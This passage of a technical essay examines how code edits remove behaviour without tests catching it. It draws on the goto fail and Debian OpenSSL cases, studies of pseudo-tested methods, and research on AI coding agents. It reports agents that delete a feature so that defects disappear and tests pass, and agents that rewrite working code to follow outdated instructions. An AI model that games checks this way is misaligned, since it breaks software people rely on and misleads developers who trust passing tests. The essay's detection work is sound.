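+        if character not in "0123456789.":
```

The function still has twelve lines and passes both tests. But it now turns `"(5.00)"` and `"-5.00"` into 5.0, so the shop charges customers it should refund.

Language models make mistakes of this kind when they tidy code. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), researchers had models repeatedly refactor code to make it more readable, then ran unit tests on the results. They found that a failed refactoring typically broke an edge case, such as empty input, and left the rest of the function working. A few failures arguably involved no loss of behaviour. In one, the model had made a function return a general `List` where the test required an `ArrayList`, a particular kind of list.

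A model that rewrites a whole function can also lose code by failing to copy it. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 212 small tasks from the history of eight open-source C projects. For a bug fix, the model received the whole file and returned a replacement for the faulty function. The researchers classified 20 patches as deleting code unrelated to the task, nine from GPT-4o, six from Ministral3 and five from Qwen3-Coder. One task was to make packcc, a parser generator, support an escaped backslash. GPT-4o's version of the function dropped three branches that handled other characters.

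The packcc tests caught that loss, but four of the 20 patches were for the file server Vsftpd, which has no test suite. The total is also probably too low, because each failed patch went into only one category. In the Collections-C library, GPT-4o removed three variables unrelated to the bug, but the patch didn't compile and isn't among the nine. All three models are well behind current ones.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested whether each block of code in agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified was necessary by undoing the blocks in turn and rerunning the task's tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in a patch were unnecessary, and 89% of those changed what the program did, though some may have added behaviour without removing any. The agents changed more lines than the projects' developers had, but 61% of the extra edits added tests and 13% added documentation,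 so the size of a patch was a poor guide to how much unrequested behaviour it changed.

### Rewrites that follow outdated instructions

An agent may also replace working code to comply with a written rule. Xu and Wu saw Codex CLI do this in 20 of 80 runs, when an outdated instruction file disagreed with the existing code. The original tests failed after 17 of the rewrites. The rewrites affected 12 of the 40 projects and removed lines from a median of nine files.

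Some conventions in the study concerned behaviour, such as how a program stores money or signals errors. Suppose the billing program stores prices in whole pence, and an old instruction asks for pounds with decimal fractions. An agent could convert the code without changing the number of lines. But Python's rounding makes `0.10 + 0.20 == 0.30` false, so a check that a customer has paid the exact amount could start to fail.

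Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The agent software presents the instruction file as instructions and the existing code as the output of a tool, and developers train models to give instructions priority. To test a remedy, they added a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed with it. Codex CLI then made no rewrites in 80 runs, and all the tests passed. The other agent in the study, Claude Code, never rewrote existing code, with or without the sentence.

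### Bypassing old code

Change C adds a `return` at the top of `parse_price`, and the 11 lines below it never run again. A tool that looks for unreachable code would find those lines, but it could easily miss a slightly different edit:

```diff
 def parse_price(text):
+    if text:
+        return float(text)
     text = text.strip()
```

Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the old code now runs only on empty text, where it raises an error because there is nothing to convert. The lines are still reachable, but they no longer do anything useful.

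A bypass also tends to make a program longer. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that when a model's passing patch kept the old logic and added a condition or bypass, the patch was larger than the developer's in 61.1% of cases. The median patch of this kind was 1.67 times the size of the developer's. The model's patch was the larger one in 97.8% of cases for GLM-4.6 but 33.0% for Opus 4.5. Few of these bypasses would have harmed users, because the developers had decided to remove the old code anyway. But if an agent bypassed code that people needed, the program would probably grow, and a developer who checked only whether it had shrunk would miss the change.

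### Apple's "goto fail" bug

In February 2014, Apple released a security update for iPhones and iPads to fix a bug that came down to one extra line. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a post by the programmer Adam Langley, quotes the faulty function from Apple's published source code. The function was part of the code that sets up encrypted connections. In simplified form, it looked like this:

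```c
    if ((err = hash_add(server_random)) != 0)
        goto fail;
    if ((err = hash_add(key_details)) != 0)
        goto fail;
        goto fail;
    if ((err = hash_finish(&result)) != 0)
        goto fail;
    /* ... check the server's signature ... */
fail:
    free_buffers();
    return err;
```

The variable `err` is zero as long as nothing has gone wrong, and `goto fail` jumps to the end of the function, which cleans up and returns `err`. In C, an `if` without braces controls only the next statement, so the extra `goto fail` runs every time, despite its indentation. Because `err` is still zero at that point, the function skips the signature check and reports success.

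The signature is supposed to prove that the server holds the private key belonging to its certificate. Without the check, an attacker who could intercept a connection could present a bank's genuine certificate, sign with another key or not sign at all, and then read or alter the traffic. Langley set up a test site that sent a genuine certificate but signed with the wrong key, so any device that loaded the page had the bug.

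Ordinary users had no reason to notice, because the function still accepted every legitimate server and had lost only the ability to reject fraudulent ones. The formal criterion counts this as a loss of behaviour, because returning an error for a forged signature is behaviour worth keeping.

Automatic tools weren't much help either. Langley compiled a tiny program with the same fault in GCC and Clang, and neither gave a warning, even with the option that is supposed to turn on all warnings. Clang had a warning for unreachable code, but that option didn't include it. A test could have caught the bug, but Langley thought it would be hard to write because it would need a separate implementation of the protocol that could send deliberately invalid messages. Langley had more faith in having a colleague review each change.

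Apple's *About the security content of iOS 7.0.6* describes the repair as "restoring missing validation steps". The checks were still in the source code, but an extra line made the program jump over them. Threatpost reasonably took Apple's wording to suggest that somebody had removed the checks. The wording fits the behavioural criterion but not the textual one. A literal ban on deleting code would forbid the obvious repair, which is to remove the extra line.

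### Disconnecting code

Code can also stay exactly as it is while the rest of the program stops using it. Each of these edits to the billing program replaces one line with another:

```diff
-        total = total + parse_price(row["amount"])
+        total = total + float(row["amount"])
```

```diff
-READERS = {"csv": read_csv, "xml": read_xml}
+READERS = {"csv": read_csv, "json": read_json}
```

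```diff
-def import_payments(path, skip_repeats=True):
+def import_payments(path, skip_repeats=False):
```

Replacing the call to `parse_price` leaves the function intact. Its two tests still pass because they call it directly, and a new test that used `"(5.00)"` would pass too. But an invoice with an amount in parentheses now stops the program, because the invoice code no longer calls the function that can read such amounts.

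The program uses the table `READERS` to look up the function for each file type. The edit adds an entry for JSON but removes the one for XML. The function `read_xml` is still in the code, but the program can no longer find it through the table.

Changing the default for `skip_repeats` from `True` to `False` stops the code from skipping repeated payment notices for every caller that relied on the default. The code that skips repeats still works, and a test that sets `skip_repeats=True` will still pass.

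Each edit has a gross count of one line removed and one added, and a check for deleted functions would find nothing. A reviewer can recognise the loss only if they know what the changed line used to connect.

### Debian's OpenSSL change

A small disconnection made encryption keys guessable on Debian, a widely used version of Linux, for about 20 months. OpenSSL, a library for encrypted communication, generates keys from a pool of unpredictable data. Its function `RAND_add` mixes new data into the pool, and `RAND_bytes` uses the pool to produce random bytes. Both functions contained this line, which mixes in the contents of `buf`, a block of memory:

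```c
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

*Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) explains that the line mattered far more in `RAND_add` than in `RAND_bytes`. In `RAND_add`, `buf` holds the new data, so without the line almost nothing unpredictable gets into the pool. In `RAND_bytes`, `buf` holds whatever was in memory before the function overwrites it with random bytes, so leaving the line out makes little difference.

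Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, flagged both lines because `buf` sometimes included memory that the program had never filled. According to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008), a Debian maintainer asked on OpenSSL's mailing list in May 2006 about removing the two lines, and admitted to having no idea how this would affect the random number generator. The maintainer quoted the lines but did not name the functions they came from. Someone who appeared to be an OpenSSL developer replied in favour of removing them if it helped with debugging.

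The maintainer then commented out both lines. Debian's copy of the source file, Young's *md_rand.c*, has the note "Don't add uninitialised data" in both places, and the comment in `RAND_bytes` still contains the old call.

After the change, `RAND_add` still accepted data and raised its estimate of how much unpredictable data the pool contained, but it didn't add the data to the pool. `RAND_bytes` was supposed to return an error if the estimate was too low, but the estimate now rose whether or not the pool had received anything. According to Cox, the only input left that was even slightly unpredictable was the number that the operating system gives each running program. As a result, there were only 32,767 possible SSH keys, which people use to log in to remote computers, of any given type and size. An attacker could generate them all in advance and try each one.

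Debian's security advisory, Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, dates the first vulnerable version to 17 September 2006. The advisory, published on 13 May 2008, urged users to replace every key they had generated with the affected versions. It also warned that DSA keys generated elsewhere were unsafe if they had been used on an affected system, because making a DSA signature requires a secret random number. Edge points out that computers without the faulty library could also be at risk if their users had copied weak keys onto them.

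The diff gave little sign of how serious the change was. In *The actual change*, Hudson (2008) describes two identical lines in completely different contexts, only one of them safe to remove, and admits to missing the difference on first reading the patch. Counting lines would not distinguish the two. In *something obvious*, Lefort (2008) noticed that `RAND_add` no longer used the contents of `buf`. But the function still advanced its position in `buf`, so a simple search for unused names would have found nothing wrong.

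Tests were no more likely to reveal the problem. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have found it, because the bytes from any single run still looked random, even though different runs had a good chance of producing the same bytes. According to a comment on Cox's post, Luciano Bello found the fault by accident when he was generating large numbers of primes and many of them were duplicates.

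OpenSSL's source code later contained a comment that read "DO NOT REMOVE THE FOLLOWING CALL TO MD_Update()!", which Maniscalco and Rowe (2010) discuss on OpenSSL's mailing list. In the code that Maniscalco quotes, the compiler leaves out that call if someone builds OpenSSL with a setting called `PURIFY`. A developer could therefore keep the line, as the comment instructs, and still build a program without the call. Rowe replied that the last time someone had tried something like this, it had produced exploitable keys on every system derived from Debian or Ubuntu.

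### Agents that remove a feature to fix a fault

The Debian maintainer silenced a warning by disabling the code that caused it. Coding agents sometimes deal with faults in a similar way. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often they do this, using 30 pull requests that each added a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Twenty-five of the pull requests contained a total of 31 planted defects, and the other five were correct. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, for example when data-handling code imported web-serving code.

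Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, listed in order of size, worked on the pull requests in Claude Code. Each model attempted every pull request five times in each set-up, which gave 125 runs per model per set-up on the defective pull requests. The agents could edit files but had no tools for compiling the code or running tests.

A scoring program classed a run as "feature removed" if all the planted defects were gone and at least one non-test file that the pull request had added was gone too. It did not count a file as gone if the agent had only renamed or moved it. Under the original rule, a file that the agent had emptied still counted as present. After reviewing some results, Wynter extended the rule to cover files with little left except blank lines, comments, braces and import lines. The extended rule also covered two pull requests whose feature was a renaming, if the agent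 had reversed that renaming. These changes moved nine runs from "repaired" to "feature removed".

Working alone, Fable removed the feature in 44 of its 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. Wynter notes that deleting the new code literally satisfied the instruction to fix any problems the pull request introduced, and was the shortest way to do so. If success meant only that the defects were gone, Fable would have succeeded in 80% of runs, ahead of Sonnet's 72%. But Fable removed the defects and kept the new files in only 45% of runs, slightly behind Sonnet's 47%. Fable also removed the feature in five of its 25 runs on pull requests without defects.

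Wynter then gave the agents findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding located a broken rule and stated what a repair should achieve. CodeAssure also has a deletion check, which tells the agent if it has removed a file that the pull request added. Wynter ran the experiment with this check on and with it off:

| Model | Features removed, working alone | With findings, deletion check off | With findings, deletion check on |
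|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

With the deletion check off, the findings made little difference to how often Sonnet removed the feature, and Haiku removed it more often than when working alone. Turning the check on greatly reduced removals for all three models. The share of runs that the scoring program counted as repaired also rose by 14 to 21 percentage points, although Fable's increase came from only a few pull requests and could be due to chance.

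The results call for caution because Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure. The outcome of every run is public, but outsiders can see the agents' diffs only under a confidentiality agreement. The deleted code was also added by the same pull request that the agent was repairing, so the study doesn't show how often agents delete features that people already use.

The deletion check also missed removals inside a file. After the main experiment, Wynter looked more closely at 851 runs that the scoring program had counted as repaired, including some from a comparison with another review tool. In 21 of them, all in Python, the agent had kept the file but removed the behaviour that the pull request added. Each time it had deleted a validator (code that checks incoming data), and nothing else in the program did the same check. The planted defect was an import that broke the project's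 rules about which parts of the code may depend on which, and deleting the validator satisfied those rules. All 21 versions compiled, and eight came from runs with the deletion check on.

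## How well a test suite detects removed behaviour

A deletion that compiles, like the removed validators in Wynter's study, can still fail the project's tests. But a test usually runs the code on one input and checks only some of what happens, so a passing test suite falls far short of proving that a change lost nothing, though developers often treat it as proof.

`parse_price` has two tests, so a pass gives direct evidence about two inputs. This version would pass both:

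```python
def parse_price(text):
    return 1200.0 if "," in text else 5.0
```

An agent is unlikely to write this, but the two tests can't tell it from the original.

### Three gaps

A test suite can pass even though a change has removed behaviour, because no test tries the affected input, no test checks the effect, or the change also deletes or alters the relevant test.

Change B gets through because neither test tries an amount in parentheses. To find untried cases, developers use a coverage tool, which lists the lines that the tests run. For the original `parse_price`, it would report that three lines never run: `negative = True`, `text = text[1:-1]` and `value = -value`. Suppose a developer responds by adding this test:

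```python
def test_accounting_zero():
    assert parse_price("(0.00)") == 0.0
```

The tests now run every line, and change B would fail them. But an agent could delete the two lines that make the number negative and still pass all three tests, because Python treats minus zero and zero as equal. The function would then read `"(5.00)"` as 5.0, and the shop would charge a customer it owed money.

Coverage doesn't show whether any test checks a line's effect. Suppose the billing program saves each order and then emails a receipt, and the only test places an order and checks that the program saved it. The test runs the line that sends the email, so the line counts as covered, but the test would still pass if an agent deleted that line.

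A change can also remove or alter the test that would have detected the deletion. If the suite did have a test for `"(5.00)"`, an agent making change B could delete that test, or edit it to expect an error. Deleting it would reduce the number of tests by one, but editing it would leave the number unchanged. Running the original tests on the new code, as Xu and Wu did, exposes both. Less obviously, a change to the program can disable a check without touching the test file. If a test checks a value only when the program supplies one, the check never runs once the code that supplies the value is deleted.

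### Repairs that pass by removing code

Qi and colleagues studied three automatic repair systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, which show what can happen when passing the tests is the only requirement.

Qi and colleagues reran the reported repairs and compared their outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches, 44 of the 120 they examined from RSRepair, and 27 of AE's 54 were right on every test input. The others had been accepted because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error, and did not check the image. The test script for PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version, so a patch could pass by crashing the script.

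The patches that did pass mostly removed functionality:

| System | Patches that passed | Equivalent to one deletion or early exit | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Often, the test that exposed the fault was the only test of the whole feature, so deleting the feature stopped the faulty behaviour without making any other test fail. One libtiff fault was in a check for numbers too large to store. In one test, the check wrongly rejected valid input, but no test required it to reject invalid input, so the systems removed it. This reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

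Kali, which can only remove functionality, did at least as well as AE and GenProg, the systems it imitated. It found passing patches for 27 of 105 faults, compared with 27 for AE and 18 for GenProg. It found correct patches for three faults, compared with three for AE and two for GenProg. With these test suites, the ability to write new code gave AE and GenProg no measurable advantage.

Better tests blocked the wrong patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches.

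A modern coding agent reads the request and the code, so it should remove features far less often than a system that searches blindly for a change that passes the tests. But its judgement doesn't improve the tests, so if it does remove a feature that only one test uses, the suite is no more likely to detect the removal than it was in 2015.

Ginelli and colleagues ran a Java version of Kali on 1,918 failed builds from a wider range of projects, each with exactly one failing test. For 52 builds (2.7%), it found a single code removal that made the tests pass, but only two of those builds got a correct patch. Kali had found such patches for 26% of the 105 earlier faults, and Ginelli and colleagues suspect that the way researchers had chosen those faults inflated the figure.

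They traced the other 50 to problems in the tests:

| Problem | Builds | Example of a removal that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test suite | 24 | The line that sets a web request's headers, because the test checked only the status code of the reply |
| Flaky test | 11 | Code that the failing test never ran, because the test failed only some of the time |
| Buggy test | 9 | New code that trimmed a command's output, because nobody had updated the test to expect trimmed output |
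| Rottening test | 6 | The line that gives a record its priority, because the test checked the priority only if the record had one |

A weak test suite fails to try some input or check some effect. A "rottening" test contains a check that runs only under some condition, so removing code can stop the check from running. When a test is flaky or buggy, the original failure was a false alarm, and the tool removed code in response to it.

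### Pseudo-tested methods

Those studies started with a failing test. One can also start with a passing suite, delete some code, and see whether any test fails.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) removed the bodies of whole methods in 21 open-source Java projects to see whether the tests would fail. Their tool empties one method that the tests run, then reruns the tests. If the method has to return a value, the tool makes it return a fixed one, and usually tries more than one, such as `true` and then `false`, or 0 and then 1. A method is pseudo-tested if no test fails on any of these versions. The researchers left out trivial methods, such as those that only read or set a stored value.

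Of 28,808 methods, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across the 21 projects and was below 7% in 14 of them. The highest share was in SCIFIO, a library for scientific images, where 62 of the 72 pseudo-tested methods were in a single class. Those 62 methods add optional details to medical images, and no test checked that the details were there.

Tests that miss removed behaviour often look reasonable at first. A class in the Commons IO library sends the same data to two places, and its test wrote data and checked that the two copies matched. With the write method emptied, both copies were empty, so the test still passed. In Commons Codec, a test called a method on a list of word pairs but never checked the results. When the researchers added the missing check, they found that one of the pairs was wrong.

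Running a method in more tests does not necessarily make its removal easier to detect. In SAT4J, a program for solving logic problems, 68 tests ran a method called `learn`, and none failed when the code inside it was removed. The method exists to make the program faster, and the tests compared only the answers, which were the same without it.

Removing code cleanly can also be harder to detect than breaking it. In one method of jsoup, a library for reading web pages, a tool introduced 69 small faults one at a time. Each fault crashed the program, so the tests failed every time. When the researchers removed the method's entire body, nothing crashed and every test passed.

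Commercial code has the same problem. Betka and Wagner (2021), in *Extreme mutation testing in practice*, applied the procedure to a large semiconductor-industry program with more than 11,000 tests. Of its 2,041 methods, 291 (14%) were pseudo-tested. The tests ran 89% of the lines in those 2,041 methods, or 82% if lines in pseudo-tested methods aren't counted.

### Removable statements

A single test that depends on one of a method's effects can be enough to keep the method from counting as pseudo-tested, even if no test would detect the removal of its other behaviour. `parse_price` is not pseudo-tested, because both of its tests fail if it returns a fixed number. But three of the seven main statements in its body can each be deleted on its own without making either test fail: the call to `strip`, the block that detects parentheses, and the block that makes the number negative.

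*Exploring Pseudo-Testedness* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2024) studies this finer check in 27 Java projects. The tests ran 50,178 statements, of which 722 (1.4%) could be deleted without a test failing. Almost half of the 722 (350) were in methods that pass the method-level check. Seven of the projects, most of them small, had no pseudo-tested methods.

One of the removable statements, in a Commons Codec method that decodes text from web addresses, raises an error if the text is malformed. A test supplied malformed text and checked that any error was of the right type, but it didn't require an error to occur. Without the statement, the method carries on and the test still passes. This kind of test is easy to write by mistake, and it can't detect when a program stops rejecting bad input.

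Some of the 722 are false alarms. Maton and colleagues examined 119 removable statements from methods that had passed the method-level check and set aside 27. Twelve did things like logging that the researchers didn't think worth testing, 11 were tool errors, and in four cases the replacement value happened to match the real one.

Deleting one statement at a time also gives a low estimate of how much could go. In `parse_price`, the line `negative = False` can't go alone, because a later line needs the variable. Once both `if` blocks have gone, nothing needs it and it can go too. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026), in *Where Tests Fall Short*, compared three ways of finding code that the tests run but don't check, using 30 Java classes with 1,480 statements that the tests ran:

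| Method | Statements found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one statement at a time | 67 | 5% |
| Trace back from each check to the statements that affected it, and list the rest | 459 | 31% |
| Keep deleting lines for as long as the tests pass | 583 | 39% |

The 39% should be read with some caution because 345 of the 583 statements came from one class, much of which loads text into lookup tables. The three methods also disagreed about which statements to list. The 67 found by single deletions were the least well tested by another measure. In the median class, the tests caught 32% of small faults planted in those statements, compared with 76% and 50% for the other two lists. A developer with little time should probably start with those 67. But an agent that rewrites a function can drop several related lines at once, as change B does, so the longer lists are closer to what an agent could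 remove unnoticed.

### AI refactorings that pass the tests

In the studies of pseudo-tested code, researchers deliberately removed code to find which deletions a test suite would miss. Their results don't measure how often AI models make changes that tests miss.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to make Python code either simpler or faster, and to return it unchanged if they couldn't do so safely. The code came from three benchmarks of programming problems, each with its own tests. The researchers then ran the old and new versions on the same inputs and compared the results, a method called differential testing. They generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each complete program, and counted two versions as different if they found a single mismatch.

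Of the 3,538 refactorings left after excluding versions that failed to compile or took too long, 933 (26%) gave a different result for at least one input. The share ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, with CodeLlama, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5 and Olmo-3 in between. All six are well behind current models, which probably make fewer such mistakes.

Of the 933 refactorings that changed behaviour, 202 (22%) passed all the existing tests. Having more tests made little difference. The tests in the APPS benchmark, about 21 per problem, missed 22.4% of the changes, while those in MBPP, three per problem, missed 21.6%. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests follow the same path through the code. APPS problems are also more complex, which makes changes in behaviour harder to detect.

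The 22% is the share of behaviour changes that the tests missed. A developer looking at a passing suite needs to know something else, namely how many of the changes that pass have altered the program. Let *r* be the share of all changes that alter behaviour and *m* the share of those that the tests miss. If every harmless change passes, then

$$\Pr(\text{altered} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{rm}{rm + (1 - r)}$$

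With *r* at 0.264 and *m* at 0.217, the result is about 7%. If a better model altered behaviour in only 5% of its refactorings and the tests still missed the same share, the result would be about 1%. How far a developer can trust a pass therefore depends on both the agent and the tests. The 1% may be too low, because a better model's remaining mistakes could be the hardest to test for. Some of the changes may also be improvements, since a mismatch doesn't show which version was right.

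### AI repairs to real projects

Benchmark problems are small, and real projects usually have larger test suites. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied 877 patches from three AI tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. Every patch had passed the tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

That benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the fault. When Wang and colleagues also ran the rest of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One of these patches changed how Django, a system for building websites, encoded data about a user's visit, and an existing function could no longer decode it. Django's suite already had a test for that function, but the benchmark hadn't run it.

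The researchers then built PatchDiff, which asks a language model to write tests that pass with the developers' patch and fail with the AI tool's patch, or the reverse. It reran each test 20 times on both versions to exclude flaky tests. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches, and more than four-fifths of those had passed the full set of existing tests.

A patch can differ from the developers' patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the reported fault but broke something that used to work. From these results, they estimated that about 11% of all the patches that passed the benchmark were wrong.

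One of the 11 was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic simplification switched off, SymPy rejected points on a plane for having "imaginary coordinates", even when the coordinates were ordinary whole numbers. SymPy's developers corrected the check. CodeStory's patch put the check under a new condition, `if evaluate:`, so that it ran only when simplification was on. Ordinary points worked again, but SymPy now also accepted imaginary coordinates when simplification was off. The code for the check was still there, and the benchmark's tests passed because none of them tested an invalid point in that mode.

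The remaining 51 patches were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, because neither the fault report nor the project specified what the program should do. For example, a patch to the plotting library Matplotlib let users save a figure to a file, but the loaded figure no longer had a link to the object that draws it, and nobody had written down whether it should. More tests would not resolve such a case until someone decided which result to keep.

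### Tests that fail when nothing is lost

A test suite can also fail after a harmless change, usually because a test depends on how the code works internally rather than on what it does.

Suppose an invoice lists the price `"5.00"` twice, and a test checks that the program calls `parse_price` exactly twice. An agent changes the program to store prices it has already parsed, so it calls the function only once. The total is the same, but the test fails. Tests like this use a mock, a stand-in for part of the program that records how other code calls it. They make sense when the number of calls matters, as with a function that charges a customer's card. For a function that only converts text, they prevent refactoring without protecting any behaviour that a user would miss.

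Other tests check code style. Some projects in SWE-bench Verified have tests that fail if a line ends with a space, and Wang and colleagues ignored patches that failed only such tests. OpenAI created the benchmark partly to address unfair tests, and had 93 developers review the original SWE-bench to filter out tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the fault.

Flaky tests can fail even when the code hasn't changed. Ginelli and colleagues reran 4,105 builds that had previously failed, and 393 passed every test, which they attributed to flaky tests.

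An agent told to make every test pass can respond to a false alarm by deleting wanted code and describing the result as a fix. In the build where new code trimmed a command's output, the program did what its developer wanted and the test was out of date, but the repair tool made the test pass by deleting the new code. In 19 of the 52 builds that had a passing code-removal patch, the projects' developers had changed the tests or the test data instead of the program.

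### Losses that may not matter

Not every undetected loss is serious. Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth testing further. The developers were happy to leave methods that produced debugging messages, had few users, were generated by another program, or seemed too simple to go wrong. They wanted more tests for core features, widely used code, and methods that check input before the program acts on it.

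Betka and Wagner similarly found that, of 25 pseudo-tested methods they examined, 14 did things like writing to a log, which the tests had never been meant to check. The other 11 exposed real weaknesses in the tests. Eight of these had tests with no checks, including one that opened and closed network connections without checking whether they worked.

So a developer who wanted a suite that could detect every possible deletion would spend most of the effort on code that hardly matters. But the lead developers were deciding whether a method deserved a test, not whether an agent could delete it. Someone may leave a one-line method untested because it is too simple to get wrong, and still need it every day. The effort of writing a test also affected the answers. Vera-Pérez and colleagues wrote the missing checks for four projects, and all four accepted them, but some developers who were only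 told about the problem agreed and did nothing.

A decision not to test something also assumes something about who will edit the code. Qi and colleagues argue that a limited test suite may be good enough for human developers, who understand the wider program and want their changes to be correct, but not for a repair system that has only the tests to guide it. A coding agent is somewhere between the two, because it can read the whole project but may not know that the shop's accountant relies on the untested log.

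## Checks that compare both text and behaviour

A developer can check both the text and the behaviour of a change, but the two checks will sometimes disagree. Suppose the developer rejects only changes that both remove text and alter results. Of the four changes to the billing program, this rule would stop B but allow C, which removes no text, and D, which alters no results. Rejecting changes that do either would stop all four, including the harmless merge in A.

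A better check uses the text to decide where to look, then runs the program to see what has changed. Removed text is especially useful for choosing inputs. Suppose a tool tests change B on 1,000 random six-character texts. If it picks from the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard, it has less than a one in 10,000 chance of trying at least one valid price in parentheses. The chance rises to about 85% if it picks only from digits, commas, points, minus signs and parentheses. A developer or a model that reads the condition B removed can write the right input immediately, because the condition contains both parentheses.

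### A combined procedure

The procedure below combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately, so the accuracy figures for each method don't show how well the whole procedure would work. It works on units such as functions, branches, comments and table entries, because a list of single lines would be too long to review and a list of files would miss most losses.

1. Before the agent starts, copy the working folder, including work that nobody has committed.
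2. After the edit, use a diff to list every unit that has lost text, and add any unit that the program can no longer reach.
3. Label each unit as moved, merged, replaced, unused or unexplained.
4. Where new code has replaced a unit, run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results.
5. Ask the developer wherever the answer depends on what the code is for.

Each label needs evidence:

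| Label | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | the same code is elsewhere and runs under the same conditions | accept |
| Merged | another copy remains and the callers now use it | accept if the copies are identical, otherwise compare behaviour |
| Replaced | new code does the unit's job | compare behaviour |
| Unused | a search and any records of use find no callers | ask about outside callers and future plans |
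| Unexplained | none of the above | ask before accepting |

Every unit should start as "unexplained". If the agent overlooks one, the developer then gets an unnecessary question instead of an unnoticed loss.

### Changes A to D

| Change | Unit on the list | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the refunds copy of `parse_price` | merged | the copies are identical, so the developer can accept it |
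| B | the body of `parse_price` | replaced | `"(5.00)"` gave -5.0 and now gives an error |
| C | the 11 lines below the new `return` | replaced | `"(5.00)"` and `"1,200.00"` now give errors |
| D | `format_price` | unused | the developer has to say whether anyone needs it |

Change A is a clear case even if other files import `parse_price` from the refunds file, because the new import line keeps the name available there.

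Change B also removes the comment that explains the accounting form, which the agent has to restore or ask about.

A diff alone would put nothing on the list for change C. A tool that looks for unreachable code would add the 11 lines, but it would miss the similar edit that puts `if text:` above the early `return`. To catch that edit, step 4 has to cover every function the diff touches, even if the agent only added lines. This takes more computing time, but it leads to more questions only when the results differ.

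Even a crude version of the list can help. Wynter's deletion check looked only for missing files but greatly reduced how often agents removed a feature to fix a fault.

### Recognising refactorings

Tools that recognise refactorings can supply some of the labels. Xu, Yang and Chen (2026) report in *SWE-Refactor* that RefactoringMiner finds 94% of the refactorings in a set of commits, and that 99% of those it reports are real. But a commit can contain other changes alongside a real refactoring. PurityChecker, an extension of RefactoringMiner, checks whether a refactoring in a Java commit is pure by matching the changed statements to rules for what each kind of refactoring may alter. Xu and colleagues report that 95% of the refactorings it classifies as pure are pure, and that it recognises 88% of the pure ones.

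PurityChecker did much worse in *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on 183 commits from seven Java projects. Every commit contained at least one refactoring, and PurityChecker returned no verdict on 65% of them. It handles only nine types of refactoring, so a commit that contains any other type is outside its scope. The totals imply that it was right about 38 of the 64 commits it did judge. The test commits were also harder than most, because the researchers deliberately included many that mixed refactoring with behaviour changes.

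PurityChecker can therefore label a few units with little effort, but any unit without a verdict has to be treated as unexplained. Xu and colleagues used it in much this way to build a benchmark of 1,099 refactorings. They kept a refactoring only if the tools found no unrelated change, the project compiled and its tests passed. They then inspected 200 by hand, and all 200 preserved behaviour. This is encouraging evidence for combining checks, but the researchers could discard doubtful cases, while a developer has to decide what to do with them.

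### Recording behaviour before the edit

If the existing tests are weak, a developer can strengthen them before the agent starts by running the current program and recording its results. Programmers call these characterisation tests. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025), a proposal for controlling AI systems that write software, describes them as recording what a program does rather than what it should do. For `parse_price`, they might look like this:

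```python
def test_recorded_results():
    assert parse_price("5.00") == 5.0
    assert parse_price("(5.00)") == -5.0
    assert parse_price("(-5.00)") == 5.0
```

Change B would fail on the second line. The third line records the function's probable bug with negative numbers in parentheses. If an agent later fixes that bug, the test will fail, and an agent told to make every test pass might put the bug back. The developer should therefore mark recorded results as observed rather than correct, and treat a failure as a reason to review the change.

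*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and benchmarks to see what evidence supports a claim that a repair is correct. When one study added automatically generated tests to a repair system, the repairs broke less of what had worked before in 16 of 19 relevant cases. The tests did little for repairs that had only partly fixed the original fault, improving two cases and making two worse. One would expect this if tests that record a program's results preserve its existing behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

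Software can write many of these tests. *RefAgent* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that refactors Java code. Before refactoring, the system generates tests from the original program with a tool called EvoSuite. If the refactored version fails these tests or the developers' own, the system sends the failures back for another attempt, up to 20 times.

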